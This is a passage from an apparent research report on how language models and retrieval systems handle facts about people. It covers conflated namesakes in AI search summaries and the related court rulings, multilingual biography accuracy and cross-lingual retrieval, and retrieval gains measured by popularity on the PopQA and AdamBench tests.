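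A Munich regional court has ruled on a merged answer, though it concerned companies rather than people. In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews included claims that two related publishers were known for dubious practices, such as luring customers into unwanted subscriptions. The publishers said the accusations concerned other firms, with which they had no connection. On 28 May, the court issued a preliminary injunction that bars Google from repeating most of the statements (LG München I, 2026). Each violation could cost Google up to €250,000.

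The judges treated the overviews as Google's own content rather than as search results, so Google could not rely on the protection that EU law gives to companies that host or link to other people's material. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that their main reason was that none of the linked pages made the summary's false connection between the publishers and the other firms. This reasoning would also fit the cases of MacIsaac and Battle, though courts elsewhere apply different law.

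Google disputes the ruling, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). By the time of the judgment, Google's overviews for these searches had changed to warn readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. The system could evidently distinguish the companies, at least after a complaint. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) reports that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech.

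In the United States, judges have let two suits over AI statements proceed without deciding whether Google is liable. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In the series, Keene befriends a suspected serial killer in prison, so the error may come from confusing two people who appear in the same story but don't share a name. One overview cited Wikipedia for the life sentence, but Keene says the article contained no such claim.

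Google argued that the overviews were not statements of fact because a disclaimer warned of possible mistakes. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed, partly because the two sides disagree about whether the disclaimer appeared. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene filed an amended complaint in October, alleging that false statements continued into late September.

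The other suit, by the activist Robby Starbuck, is about alleged inventions, not merged identities. In July 2026 a Delaware judge rejected Google's request to dismiss it, but relied on established defamation law and expressly avoided the new questions that AI raises. The judge also had to assume at that stage that Starbuck's allegations were true. The ruling therefore doesn't settle who is liable when a summary joins true facts about two people.

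### Why unique identifiers are not enough

Wikidata and similar databases handle shared names by attaching every fact to a person's unique identifier instead of the name. Once a system has established that the user means the painter Halina Rudek, it can put only her record in the prompt. The model then has no retrieved facts about the violinist to mix in. WhoQA supports this approach, since all the models did well when they received only one person's text.

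Identifiers help mainly when the system uses them to decide what goes into the prompt. Including them in the prompt as labels helps much less. The titles in Chiang and Lee's experiment worked like identifiers, since "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)" refers to exactly one person, but Llama-13b-chat still merged the two men.

The system must first choose an identifier, but AdamRAG's filters can't select the right one of the four Halina Rudeks from the name alone. If the system picks a record anyway, it avoids conflation but may give a consistent, well-sourced account of the wrong person. That error could be harder to notice than a merged biography, which sometimes contradicts itself.

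People outside such databases have no identifier. Chiang and Lee give the example of a doctoral student in computer science who isn't in Wikipedia. A search might find a LinkedIn profile and several pages of research papers under the student's name. To assign an identifier, someone would first have to work out which pages belong to the same person, for example by checking whether the profile links to a homepage that lists the papers. If they get this wrong, the record will mix up different people, and even a model that copies it perfectly will repeat the error.

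Neither Battle nor MacIsaac had exactly the same full name as the man he was confused with, so requiring an exact match on the full name would have kept the other man's crimes out of both summaries. But it would also make a search miss anyone recorded under another version of their name, as Adam Kalai is.

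## People recorded in languages other than English

Exact name matching fails most obviously when two texts write a name in different scripts. The English Wikipedia article on one South Korean forensic psychologist is titled "Soo Jung Lee". Other English texts put her family name first, as Lee Soo-jung, and Korean texts write 이수정.

"Non-English" can describe the language of the question, the language of the sources, or where the person comes from. These don't always match. A user may ask in Korean about Abraham Lincoln, whose best sources are in English, or in English about a Korean person whose best source may be a Korean page. Most studies vary only one or two of these three factors, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

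### Answers from memory

In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in nine languages for biographies of the people who led each country in 2015. They ran the queries in early 2024, translated the answers into English and calculated FActScores against English Wikipedia. The table shows GPT-4's scores for seven of the languages, by the leader's continent.

| Language | Africa | Americas | Asia | Europe | All |
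|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 62.4% | 64.1% | 62.7% | 64.0% | 63.3% |
| Swahili | 64.3% | 63.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 61.9% |
| English | 60.7% | 63.2% | 61.3% | 60.7% | 61.5% |
| Bengali | 57.9% | 57.4% | 58.5% | 58.9% | 58.2% |
| Arabic | 49.3% | 55.9% | 48.5% | 52.2% | 51.5% |
| Korean | 48.1% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 47.6% | 48.7% |
| Chinese | 45.3% | 50.2% | 47.9% | 51.4% | 48.7% |

GPT-4 favoured American and European leaders in most languages, as Shafayat and colleagues stress, but the differences between continents are small compared with those between languages. The researchers also write that English kept an advantage in accuracy, but Spanish and Swahili score slightly higher in this table. English biographies had clearly more correct facts because they were longer.

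A head of state has many sources in many languages, so this test probably understates how much origin matters for less prominent people.

The language gap was already shrinking. In Bengali, GPT-3.5 scored 12% and GPT-4 scored 58%. GPT-4o, a slightly later model, scored 58% in both Bengali and English, and its lowest score was 51%, in Arabic.

*Multilingual hallucination gaps* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) had six open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2 and Aya 23 families write biographies of the same 485 people in 19 languages. Everyone chosen had a Wikipedia page in all 19 languages, and as a result a large share were American. Each request was either entirely in the target language or in English with an instruction such as "in Swahili" at the end. The table groups the languages by how much web text exists in them.

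| Language of the biography | English request, checked against English Wikipedia | Request in the language, checked against English Wikipedia | Request in the language, checked against that language's Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.7% | 71.8% | 70.3% |
| Much text (e.g. French, Japanese) | 70.2% | 69.3% | 58.5% |
| Medium (e.g. Arabic, Korean) | 64.7% | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| Little text (e.g. Bengali, Swahili) | 56.9% | 47.6% | 44.4% |

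For languages with little text, putting the request in English raised the score from 47.6% to 56.9%, although the biography was still in Bengali or Swahili. This suggests that the models had some of the facts in memory but failed to use them when the request was in the other language, which is the kind of failure Kim describes. But Chataigner and colleagues dropped answers in the wrong language, which left different sets of answers to score for the two kinds of request, and this may explain part of the difference. In Malay and Javanese, the models rarely wrote in the right language.

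How often models decline to answer also varies by language. Vu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 100 biographies in each of three languages, and native speakers judged them.

| Language | Declined | Irrelevant | Relevant | FActScore of the relevant ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 27% | 1% | 72% | 82.9% |
| Arabic | 29% | 8% | 63% | 74.3% |
| Bengali | 3% | 29% | 68% | 72.0% |

GPT-4 hardly ever declined to answer in Bengali, and its rate of irrelevant biographies in Bengali was about the same as its rate of refusals in Spanish. The FActScore does not reflect this because it covers only relevant answers. The lists of people also differed between languages, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, the near absence of refusals in Bengali is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a model abstains when it lacks information.

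All these figures describe models from 2023 and 2024. Current models are much stronger, but newer tests still show problems. AdamBench, the 2025 question set by Cekinmez and colleagues, compares English with native-language questions. Brzezinka's tests showed that even Bielik, a model built for Polish, can invent facts about a Polish athlete as famous as Robert Lewandowski.

### How scoring distorts the comparison

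The last two columns of the table by Chataigner and colleagues give scores for the same biographies. For the medium group, the score still falls from 61.3% to 47.8% when the grader switches from English Wikipedia to the Wikipedia in the biography's language. The scores in the English row differ by 3.4 points across three nearly identical set-ups, which gives an idea of the noise. The 13.5-point drop must therefore come mostly from the reference or the grader.

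Most non-English Wikipedia articles are shorter than their English counterparts, so they support fewer true statements. For each language, Shafayat and colleagues started with a random sample and chose the 100 people with the longest articles who also had an English article. After translation into English, the Korean articles averaged 1,521 words, while the English ones on the same people averaged 5,144. For Swahili, the averages were 866 and 5,003. The shorter the article, the further the FActScore was from the one based on English Wikipedia. Pooling the French, Spanish and German articles brought the error close to zero.

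English Wikipedia is a poor reference for people better known to editors in other languages. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment*, studied 300 women with an English page and a page in French, Chinese or Azerbaijani. They favoured women whose non-English page was richer. On average, the English page yielded 31 claims and the other page 89.

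| Claims on the local page | Share |
|---|---|
| The English page covers them fully | 13.9% |
| They add detail to a claim on the English page | 26.2% |
| They conflict with the English page | 11.4% |
| The English page has nothing comparable | 48.6% |

Suppose a model wrote a biography that repeated every claim on the local page, all of them true. Its FActScore against the English page would be about 14%. A developer who looked only at that score would conclude that the model had invented most of the woman's life.

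Switching to the local-language Wikipedia helps for some languages and people but not others. Vu and colleagues had annotators check facts about 32 people per language against the native Wikipedia, the English Wikipedia and the whole internet, and treated what they found on the internet as correct. Spanish and Arabic Wikipedia worked better than English for locally popular people. Bengali Wikipedia did worse than English even for local people, because it covers so little. But English Wikipedia was also less reliable for Bengali local figures than for international ones, so neither Wikipedia was a good reference for them. Searching the whole web helped most in Arabic and Bengali.

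Automatic graders are also weaker in some languages. When GPT-3.5 split texts into atomic facts, Vu and colleagues found 0.25 errors per sentence in Spanish and 0.58 in Bengali, where it sometimes listed "facts" that weren't in the text. GPT-4's rates were 0.08 and 0.14. In judging whether facts were supported, GPT-4 accepted too many in all three languages, while Gemini Pro accepted too few.

Translating the biography into English before grading avoids much of this. Shafayat and colleagues took English biographies that people had already graded, translated them into eight languages, and ran them through their grader, which translates everything back. The average score stayed within about four points of the human one. However, an accurate statement about Lee that appears only on her Korean page would still count as unsupported, because translation can't add a fact that the reference lacks.

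### One name in several scripts

A system that looks people up first has to find the person's page. Korean names have no single spelling in the Latin alphabet, so 이수정 can become Lee Soo-jung, Lee Su-jeong or Yi Su-jeong. Programs that match words treat these as different words, and the Korean spelling shares no letters with any of them. Word matching therefore loses its advantage with rare names when the page has the name in another script.

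A database can store several versions of a name, but only if someone has entered them, and just 16.3% of the records in AdamDB have a Polish name. Embeddings can link "psychologist" to the Korean word for it, but they handle rare names poorly, so they have difficulty matching two spellings of such a name.

The memory tests above mostly avoid this problem. Shafayat and colleagues took the local spelling of each leader's name from the links between Wikipedia editions or from GPT-4, and native speakers who checked a sample found almost all the spellings correct. A user who has only heard a name, or seen it in one newspaper, has no such help finding the local spelling.

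In *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that native titles, aliases and scripts help a search find local pages, and that translating the question into English removes them. Their method, DELTA, combines English and local-language wording in a single query and repeats some parts to give them more weight. It did better than translation into English on general questions. A query about Lee might contain both "Lee Soo-jung" and "이수정". But each added spelling may also bring in more namesakes, so the system would need another detail, such as her profession, to choose among them.

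### Searching across languages

Even without a naming problem, a retriever may rank a page lower because of its language. In *The Cross-Lingual Cost*, Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025) varied the language of the question and the source independently, using laws and travel advice from the United Arab Emirates that exist in both Arabic and English. They put one randomly chosen version of each document into the collection and generated questions in either language. The table shows how often the top 20 passages contained the answer to a legal question, for two widely used embedding models.

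| Question | Document | BGE-M3 | Multilingual-E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 92% | 88% |
| Arabic | English | 89% | 51% |
| English | Arabic | 56% | 41% |
| English | English | 86% | 88% |

Both models did worst when an English question had its answer in an Arabic document. With BGE-M3, the complete system answered only 30% of these legal questions correctly, compared with 68% when the question and document were both in English. Without any documents, the language model got 27% right overall, so retrieval added little for the hardest combination. These questions were about laws rather than people, but an English question about someone whose sources are in Arabic involves the same combination of languages.

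Amiraz and colleagues found that the retriever could match an English question with Arabic passages, but ranked those passages badly when the search also included English ones. When they searched only the documents in the right language, the difference between the four combinations of question and document language nearly vanished.

Suppose the only passage with the answer is in Arabic and has a similarity of 0.70 to an English question, while twenty English passages on related topics have similarities of 0.72, partly because they share the question's language. If the system keeps the top 20 passages, it drops the Arabic one. If it keeps the top ten from each language, the Arabic passage competes only with other Arabic passages. Amiraz and colleagues tried this equal split, and success rose by 3 to 5 percentage points with BGE-M3 and by about 20 with Multilingual-E5. An equal split is harder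 to apply to Wikipedia, which has editions in hundreds of languages that vary greatly in size.

Other retrievers tend to do the opposite and rank a translation above the version that the user can read. *MLAIRE* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 retrievers on collections that contain the same passages in many languages. The table covers 12 languages. The first score measures how high a retriever ranks all versions of the right passage, out of 100. The second is how often it ranks the version in the question's language above the translations.

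| Retriever | Ranking of the right content | Question's language first |
|---|---|---|
| pplx-embed-v1-4b | 94.9 | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 92.4 | 76.5% |
| multilingual-e5-large | 69.9 | 99.9% |
| BM25 (word matching) | 23.3 | 98.8% |

BM25's score of 23.3 is better than it looks, because a retriever that always ranked the right passage in the question's language first, but found none of the 11 translations, would score only about 20 on this measure. Such a retriever would be fine for a Korean question about someone with a good Korean page, but useless for an English question about the same person if only the Korean page had the answer.

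A search result in the right language but about the wrong subject can have serious consequences for a biography. In a larger test with 122 languages, 43.7% of BM25's top results were of this kind. For a search on Lee, such a result might be a Korean page about a different 이수정. The right page in the wrong language is a smaller problem because many models can read it, but small models still answer less accurately from it. When Jang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B non-English questions, it answered less accurately when given the correct passage in English than when given it in the question's language.

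### When the pages disagree

When a prompt contains pages in several languages, the model has to select which to use. In *Linguistic Nepotism* (2026, first released in 2025), Ki, Carpuat and colleagues tested how six open models do this. They gave each model an English question, several relevant documents and a sentence from a report, and checked whether it cited the right document for the sentence. Then they translated that document and left everything else in English.

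Citation accuracy fell for every model and every language tested when the right document was not in English. Llama 3.3 70B cited the right document 85.9% of the time when it was in English, 77.4% when it was in French and 67.3% when it was in Swahili. For the much smaller Qwen3 8B, the figures were 62.6%, 48.4% and 30.4%. When the question was in another language, the models tended to favour documents in that language instead. In a further test with one relevant and one irrelevant document, they were more likely to cite the irrelevant one if it was in English and the relevant one was not.

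These results concern citations in answers to general questions, with machine-translated documents. They don't show how often a model would state a wrong fact about a person. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study also led by Dayeon Ki, comes closer to measuring that. The researchers wrote about 12,000 questions, about people and other subjects, from facts that editors had added to French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia and that the English page lacked. They gave each model both pages and changed only the language of the question. To prevent models from answering from memory, they used only facts that were newer than the model's training data and that it couldn't give without the pages.

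The page on Soo Jung Lee is one of their examples. According to the Korean page, she published a book in 2020 about profiling in crime films, written with Lee Da-hye. The English page doesn't mention a co-author. This is a gap, because only one page has the fact. A model given both pages should name Lee Da-hye as the co-author, whether the question is in Korean or English.

The researchers then created a conflict by adding a false sentence to a copy of the English page that named Kim Da-hye as the co-author. A model that favours the language of the question would tell a Korean reader that the co-author was Lee Da-hye and an English reader that it was Kim Da-hye. Both answers would match a retrieved page and could come with a citation, but neither reader would learn that the pages disagree.

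The table shows how often four of the eight models gave the fact from the local page in a smaller test with 100 questions. For this test, the researchers added four documents from a web search to the two Wikipedia pages.

| Model | Gap, local-language question | Gap, English question | Conflict, local-language question | Conflict, English question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3% | 68.7% | 76.1% | 10.5% |
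| GPT-4.1 | 95.2% | 90.6% | 75.5% | 23.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95.8% | 93.7% | 78.2% | 26.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.4% | 95.1% | 84.9% | 16.8% |

The stronger models handled gaps well, but being stronger did not protect them under conflict. When there was a gap, GPT-5.5 found the fact on the local page almost every time, in either language. Under conflict, it gave that fact in 84.9% of its answers to local-language questions but only 16.8% of its answers to English ones. In the main test, with just the two Wikipedia pages, the average difference under conflict was 55.7 percentage points.

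This preference is for the language of the question, not for English in general. When Ki and colleagues swapped the facts, putting the original on the English page and the false one on the local-language page, the pattern reversed. GPT-5.5 then gave the original fact for 76.5% of English questions and 20.4% of local-language ones. Strong models seem to use language mainly to choose between pages that disagree. They will answer an English question from a Korean page if only that page has the answer, but they follow the English page if the two conflict.

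The conflicts in *Where's Waldo?* are artificial, so how much this matters depends on how often real pages disagree. Song and colleagues found conflicts in 11.4% of the claims on local pages, or about ten per woman. That may be too high, because a classifier assigned the labels and some of the conflicts may reflect missing context or pages written at different times. Even if only a quarter are real, the average biography in their collection would contain two or three facts that depend on the language of the question.

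Ki and colleagues also tried to weaken the preference inside the three open models. Switching off eight of the components most associated with it reduced the difference by only about five points. Further training cut the difference for Llama 3.1 8B from 63.0 to 1.5 points on questions where the preference had been present, but the researchers had to specify during training which page was right. That information usually isn't available when a system looks up a real person, and the local page can be the one with the mistake.

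### Adding local facts to English biographies

If an English page lacks what the local page says, one could add the missing facts before anyone asks a question. Song and colleagues tried this with their 300 women. Their method has three steps:

1. Extract short English claims from both pages.
2. Compare them, and drop the local claims that the English page already covers.
3. Give a language model the English page and the remaining claims, and have it rewrite the page.

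They compared this with giving the model the whole local page, in the original or in translation. The figures are averages over three languages and three models. The number of added claims is an estimate.

| What the model received | Supported claims added | Share of all claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| The local page | 15.9 | 29.5% |
| A translation of it | 19.1 | 29.6% |
| Selected claims | 20.5 | 23.5% |

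Selecting the claims first gave the best result on both measures, but only around a quarter of the claims to be added, about 77 per woman, appeared in the new text as supported facts. The remaining errors included wrong dates, places and details of education. Results were worse for Azerbaijani than for French or Chinese, partly because the software missed more of the claims on Azerbaijani pages.

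The 23.5% error rate probably overstates how much the models invented. Song and colleagues checked each claim against both original pages and counted it as an error if either page contradicted it. If the French page gives a woman's birth year as 1931 and the English page gives 1932, the new page will contain an "error" whichever year it uses. The selection step also deliberately keeps conflicting claims, so the model often receives both versions and has to choose.

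An enriched page could let an English search find facts that used to exist only in French or Chinese. It could also hide a disagreement by reducing it to a single confident sentence. For real use, Song and colleagues suggest showing human editors the source of each claim and leaving out unresolved conflicts.

### What translation can and cannot fix

Developers often translate a question into English before searching, and this works well on standard tests. Park and colleagues tried it on three large models with questions in Arabic, German, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Chinese. The systems searched Wikipedia in English and in the language of the question. Translation improved the answers in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language, and only Qwen3-235B in German did worse. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the score for Korean questions rose from 36.0% to 47.7%.

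The main reason was that English Wikipedia contained the answers to 73.3% of the questions, while none of the other six Wikipedias contained more than 1.4%. This is not surprising, because the questions were professionally translated from English. Translating the question therefore helps a Korean user who asks about Abraham Lincoln. It may do harm when the question is about Lee and the answer exists only in Korean, because it removes the Korean spelling of her name and makes English pages rank higher.

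For an English question about Lee, it would help to translate in the other direction, into Korean. A system could search with both versions of the question and take some results from each language, which would also keep English pages from crowding out the Korean one. It would still need the right Korean spelling of the name, because if the translator turns "Soo Jung Lee" into the wrong characters, the system will search for someone else.

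Translating the sources into English lets the retriever compare passages in a single language and helps models that process Korean or Swahili poorly. In Song and colleagues' experiment, translation increased the number of supported additions but didn't change the error rate. Translation can also introduce new errors. Shafayat and colleagues decided against ordinary translation software for their biographies because it didn't keep the person's gender consistent.

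Neither kind of translation resolves a conflict between sources. If both pages about Lee are in English, the model can no longer favour the one in the question's language, but one page still gives the co-author as Lee Da-hye and the other as Kim Da-hye. Someone has to check the book to find out which is right.

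## How much retrieval helps, by how well known the person is

Shared names, foreign spellings and conflicting pages can make retrieval fail. Researchers test whether it still helps on balance by asking a model the same questions with and without retrieved text. If they also know how popular each person is, they can see how the benefit varies with popularity.

### PopQA

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) ran this comparison on a large scale in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, which introduced the PopQA questions. They drew about 14,000 facts of 16 kinds from Wikidata and turned each into a question using a fixed template, such as "In what city was … born?" or "Who is the father of …?" They measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Many of the questions are about films, books or places, so PopQA only partly tests knowledge about people.

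The ten models in the study are very old. The best, a version of GPT-3 from 2022, answered about 35% of the questions correctly from memory. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, it got 19% right, while smaller models with 6 billion and 20 billion weights got 15% and 16%. The larger models had mostly learned more about popular subjects.

Popularity mattered less for questions with guessable answers, such as a person's country or sport, which the models answered fairly well even for obscure people. A model with no information about Halina Rudek can still guess from her name that she is Polish, but the name gives no clue to her occupation. A test with many guessable questions therefore overstates a model's knowledge of obscure people.

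Mallen and colleagues tested retrieval by searching Wikipedia and putting the highest-ranked paragraph in the prompt. With Contriever, an embedding retriever, GPT-3's accuracy rose by 7 percentage points. The gain was largest for unpopular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular ones, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and retrieved text beat GPT-3 without retrieved text.

The 7 points are the difference between a larger gain and a loss:

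| GPT-3's answer | Share of questions | Retrieved paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without retrieval | 24% | 83% |
| Right only with retrieval | 17% | 88% |
| Right only without retrieval | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both times | 49% | 11% |

The benefit of retrieval also depends on whether the search finds a paragraph containing the answer. It did for 42% of the questions, and on those retrieval raised GPT-3's accuracy from 51% to 84%. On the other 58%, retrieval lowered accuracy from 22% to about 10%. GPT-3 missed about two thirds of the questions in this group that it had answered correctly without retrieval, though it got a few new ones right.

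Most of the harm from retrieval affected popular subjects, because GPT-3 already knew many of those answers and retrieval could replace them with wrong ones. If a model correctly answers 20% of questions about obscure people from memory, even a useless search can't lower its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

### Retrieving only when popularity is low

Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed Adaptive Retrieval, in which the model looks up subjects below a certain popularity and answers from memory about the rest. They set a separate threshold for each kind of question, choosing the one that gave the highest accuracy on a sample.

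Suppose a model gets these (made-up) results on birthplace questions, with equally many questions in each group:

| Monthly page views | From memory | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 20% | 45% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 40% | 50% |
| Over 10,000 | 80% | 70% |

The model averages 47% if it never retrieves, 55% if it always does, and 58% if it retrieves only for subjects with up to 10,000 views.

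The best version of Adaptive Retrieval brought GPT-3 to 46.5% on PopQA, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. It used Contriever to retrieve text for questions about less popular subjects. For the others, GPT-3 generated a background paragraph without retrieval and then answered. Adaptive Retrieval also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by about half, since prompts without retrieved text are shorter. Small models gained little from it because they stored so few facts that retrieval was almost always the better choice.

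The rule is harder to apply to real questions about people. Every PopQA question links to the subject's Wikidata entry, so the page views are easy to find, but a user supplies only a name. If the system uses the page views of the most famous Halina Rudek when the user meant one of the other three, it may answer from memory without searching, even though questions about less well-known people are the ones that need a search.

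Better retrievers also weaken the case for the rule. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues repeated the PopQA test with GPT-3.5, an old model, and several retrieval methods, including RPDR, a retriever they trained on questions about little-viewed subjects.

| Source of GPT-3.5's answer | Rare subjects | In between | Well-known subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 22.7% | 36.4% | 50.3% |
| BM25 (word matching) | 30.5% | 31.8% | 42.6% |
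| Contriever | 29.7% | 41.5% | 52.7% |
| RPDR | 41.4% | 42.9% | 52.1% |

Retrieval by word matching helped with rare subjects but lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on well-known ones by almost eight points. Contriever and RPDR each raised accuracy on well-known subjects slightly. Retrieval therefore doesn't have to harm answers about famous people, though it improves them much less than answers about obscure people.

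The low scores are partly due to the questions. Zhang and colleagues looked at 50 failed searches and attributed 24% of them to ambiguity. One question asked who created *Finale*, which is the title of both an album and a song, but the answer key accepted only one creator. The scoring also required the exact wording of the key, so a model could lose a point for answering "novel" where the key had "fiction".

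### How AdamBench works

AdamBench is a set of multiple-choice questions that Cekinmez and colleagues made to test AdamRAG, the biography system that adds a record from their database to the prompt. Unlike PopQA, it is entirely about people. They chose about 1,650 of them in four steps:

1. Give each country a number *k*, which is five times its share of the world's population plus 0.01, rounded up.
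2. Rank the country's people in AdamDB by views of their English Wikipedia pages. The top tier is the first 5*k* people, the bottom tier is the last 25%, and the middle tier is everyone else.
3. Within each tier, group people with similar biographies and birth dates.
4. From each group in the top and middle tiers, take the most typical person. From each group in the bottom tier, take the person with the most page views.

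The population shares must be in percent, because fractions would give every country a *k* of 1 and produce far fewer than 1,650 people. A country with 0.7% of the world's population would get 3.51, rounded up to 4, so its top tier would be its 20 most viewed people.

A language model then received each person's names and Wikipedia summary, and wrote a short biography and the questions. The questions follow Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme that teachers use to rank mental tasks: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. For Albert Einstein, a remembering question might be about his birth date, an applying question about how his work relates to GPS, and a creating question about an imaginary conversation with a modern physicist. Each question exists in English and in the main language of the person's birthplace.

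Cekinmez and colleagues tested two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4, and two small open ones, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows their accuracy on the English remembering questions, first from memory and then with AdamRAG.

| Model | Least-known tier | Middle tier | Best-known tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.2% → 98.3% | 82.4% → 99.3% | 89.5% → 98.2% |
| GPT-4 | 63.5% → 95.5% | 72.2% → 95.6% | 78.3% → 95.8% |
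| Gemma 3 12B | 19.0% → 96.9% | 22.9% → 95.8% | 45.7% → 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.7% → 96.6% | 20.8% → 97.2% | 26.4% → 95.8% |

Random guessing gives 25% on questions with four options and 20% on questions with five, so the two small models had apparently learned almost nothing about the least-known people. With a record in the prompt, they did about as well as GPT-4. Without retrieval, GPT-4 scored 14.8 points higher on the best-known tier than on the least-known one. Retrieval reduced the difference to 0.3 points.

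### Which questions were hard

When models answered from memory, the results in Cekinmez and colleagues' study were nearly the opposite of their claim that models were most accurate at the lower levels, such as remembering, and weaker at the higher ones. On the least-known tier, GPT-4 got 63.5% of remembering questions right, but 91.1% of evaluating questions and 91.3% of creating questions. Gemma got 19.0% at remembering and 57.0% at understanding. Remembering became the easiest level for the small models only when they had the record.

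The likely reason is that a model can answer many of the higher-level questions without knowing much about the person. Someone who knows physics can pick the most sensible link between relativity and GPS without having read a biography of Einstein. A date of birth is arbitrary, so a model must either remember it or read it. The remembering questions are therefore the best test of lookup in AdamBench, and lookup helped most on them.

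Oddly, when Gemma was given a record, it scored lower on questions about famous people than on those about little-known ones. It scored 96.9% on remembering questions about the least-known tier but 85.7% on those about the best-known. On applying questions, its score fell from 84.2% for the least-known tier to 78.5% for the middle tier and 68.0% for the best-known. Retrieval still helped Gemma with famous people, but it raised their score on applying questions by only 4.2 points, from 63.8% to 68.0%.

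Retrieval made Gemini less accurate on the best-known tier. Its score fell from 97.2% from memory to 91.1% with retrieval on applying questions, and from 96.2% to 91.3% on evaluating questions. One explanation is that Gemini's training covered more about these people than the record did, and it relied too much on the record. Another is that the search sometimes returned a namesake. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between these explanations, but they fit the PopQA finding that retrieval can do more harm when a model can already answer questions about the subject from memory.

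### Weaknesses of the test

AdamBench is close to a reading test. Its questions come from Wikipedia summaries and its records from Wikidata and Wikipedia, so the prompt will usually contain the answer if the search succeeds. Everyone in the test also has a record, because Cekinmez and colleagues chose the people from their own database. This design almost guarantees that a correct record exists and contains the fact, but a user who asks for the title of Adam Kalai's thesis can't be sure of either.

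The 96.9% for Gemma suggests that the search nearly always found the right person. The search may have been easier than usual, because a question that a model writes from someone's Wikipedia summary probably contains more identifying detail than a question like "Where does Halina Rudek come from?"

People in the least-known tier are also better known than its name suggests. AdamDB includes only people whose English Wikipedia page had at least one view in 2024. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, about whom ChatGPT invented a murder conviction, would not be in any tier. The test also takes the most viewed person from each group in the bottom tier, so if people in a country's bottom quarter have between 1 and 300 views a year, most of those chosen will be closer to 300. The tiers are relative to each country, so a person in the bottom tier of a large country may have more readers than someone in the top tier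 of a small one.

Multiple choice is a more basic problem, because a model that only picks a letter can't make up a fact. If it doesn't know someone's birthday, it has a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly from four options, but about one in 365 if it must produce the day itself. GPT-4 scored 63.5% from memory, but it could invent facts much more often in free text than that score suggests.

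AdamBench also has no reported option to decline, and accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model guesses. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of them correctly and 75% incorrectly, declining almost none. Its gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. AdamBench's measure would rate o4-mini slightly higher, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

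Finally, Cekinmez and colleagues compare AdamRAG only with no retrieval. A paragraph from the person's Wikipedia page might have worked just as well on these questions. The results support giving a model good material about a person, but they are not evidence that structured records or AdamRAG's filters are better than an ordinary search.

### Native languages and photographs

According to Cekinmez and colleagues, models answering from memory did slightly but consistently better when the question was in the person's native language, and retrieval nearly removed the difference. On remembering questions about people in the least-known tier, only Gemini clearly showed this advantage when answering from memory, scoring 86.5% in the native language and 73.2% in English. The other three models' scores differed by less than two points between languages.

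With retrieval, GPT-4 was about equally good in English (95.5%) and the native language (96.2%). The small models were not. On understanding questions about the least-known tier, the gap was large even with a record in the prompt:

| Model with retrieval | English question | Native-language question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.8% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.9% | 49.9% |

Without retrieval, Gemma's gap was about ten points, so retrieval doubled it. AdamDB has names in many languages, but its biographies are probably in English. A small model may therefore have had to read an English record and choose among answers in Polish or Korean, which is harder than doing both in English.

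We can learn little from this comparison about people whose main sources are in a language other than English. Everyone in AdamBench has an English Wikipedia page, and their native language is assigned only by city of birth. The American violinist Halina Rudek would get Polish questions because she was born in Warsaw, even if most texts about her were in English.

Retrieval did less well in the tests with photographs, where the model received a picture of the person's face and AdamRAG searched its database for similar faces. The table shows accuracy on the English remembering questions, without and with retrieval.

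| Model | Least-known tier | Best-known tier |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.7% → 69.6% | 84.9% → 90.7% |
| GPT-4 | 24.9% → 42.5% | 31.0% → 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.3% → 43.7% | 48.9% → 66.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.0% → 43.9% | 40.2% → 60.4% |

For the least-known tier, image retrieval added 3 to 18 points, compared with 25 to 78 points for text retrieval. It also helped more with questions about famous people than obscure ones, the reverse of the text results. A likely reason is that faces are harder to match than names, particularly when there are few good photographs of the person. The system can also pass up to five candidates to the model, so the model may still have to select among several people even when the search succeeds.

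The photograph questions may differ from the text questions, because Gemma did much better on them from memory (40.3% against 19.0%). Even so, the comparison suggests that the large gains for obscure people depend on an easy search, and that retrieval no longer helps them more than well-known people when the person is hard to identify.

### Current assistants with and without web search

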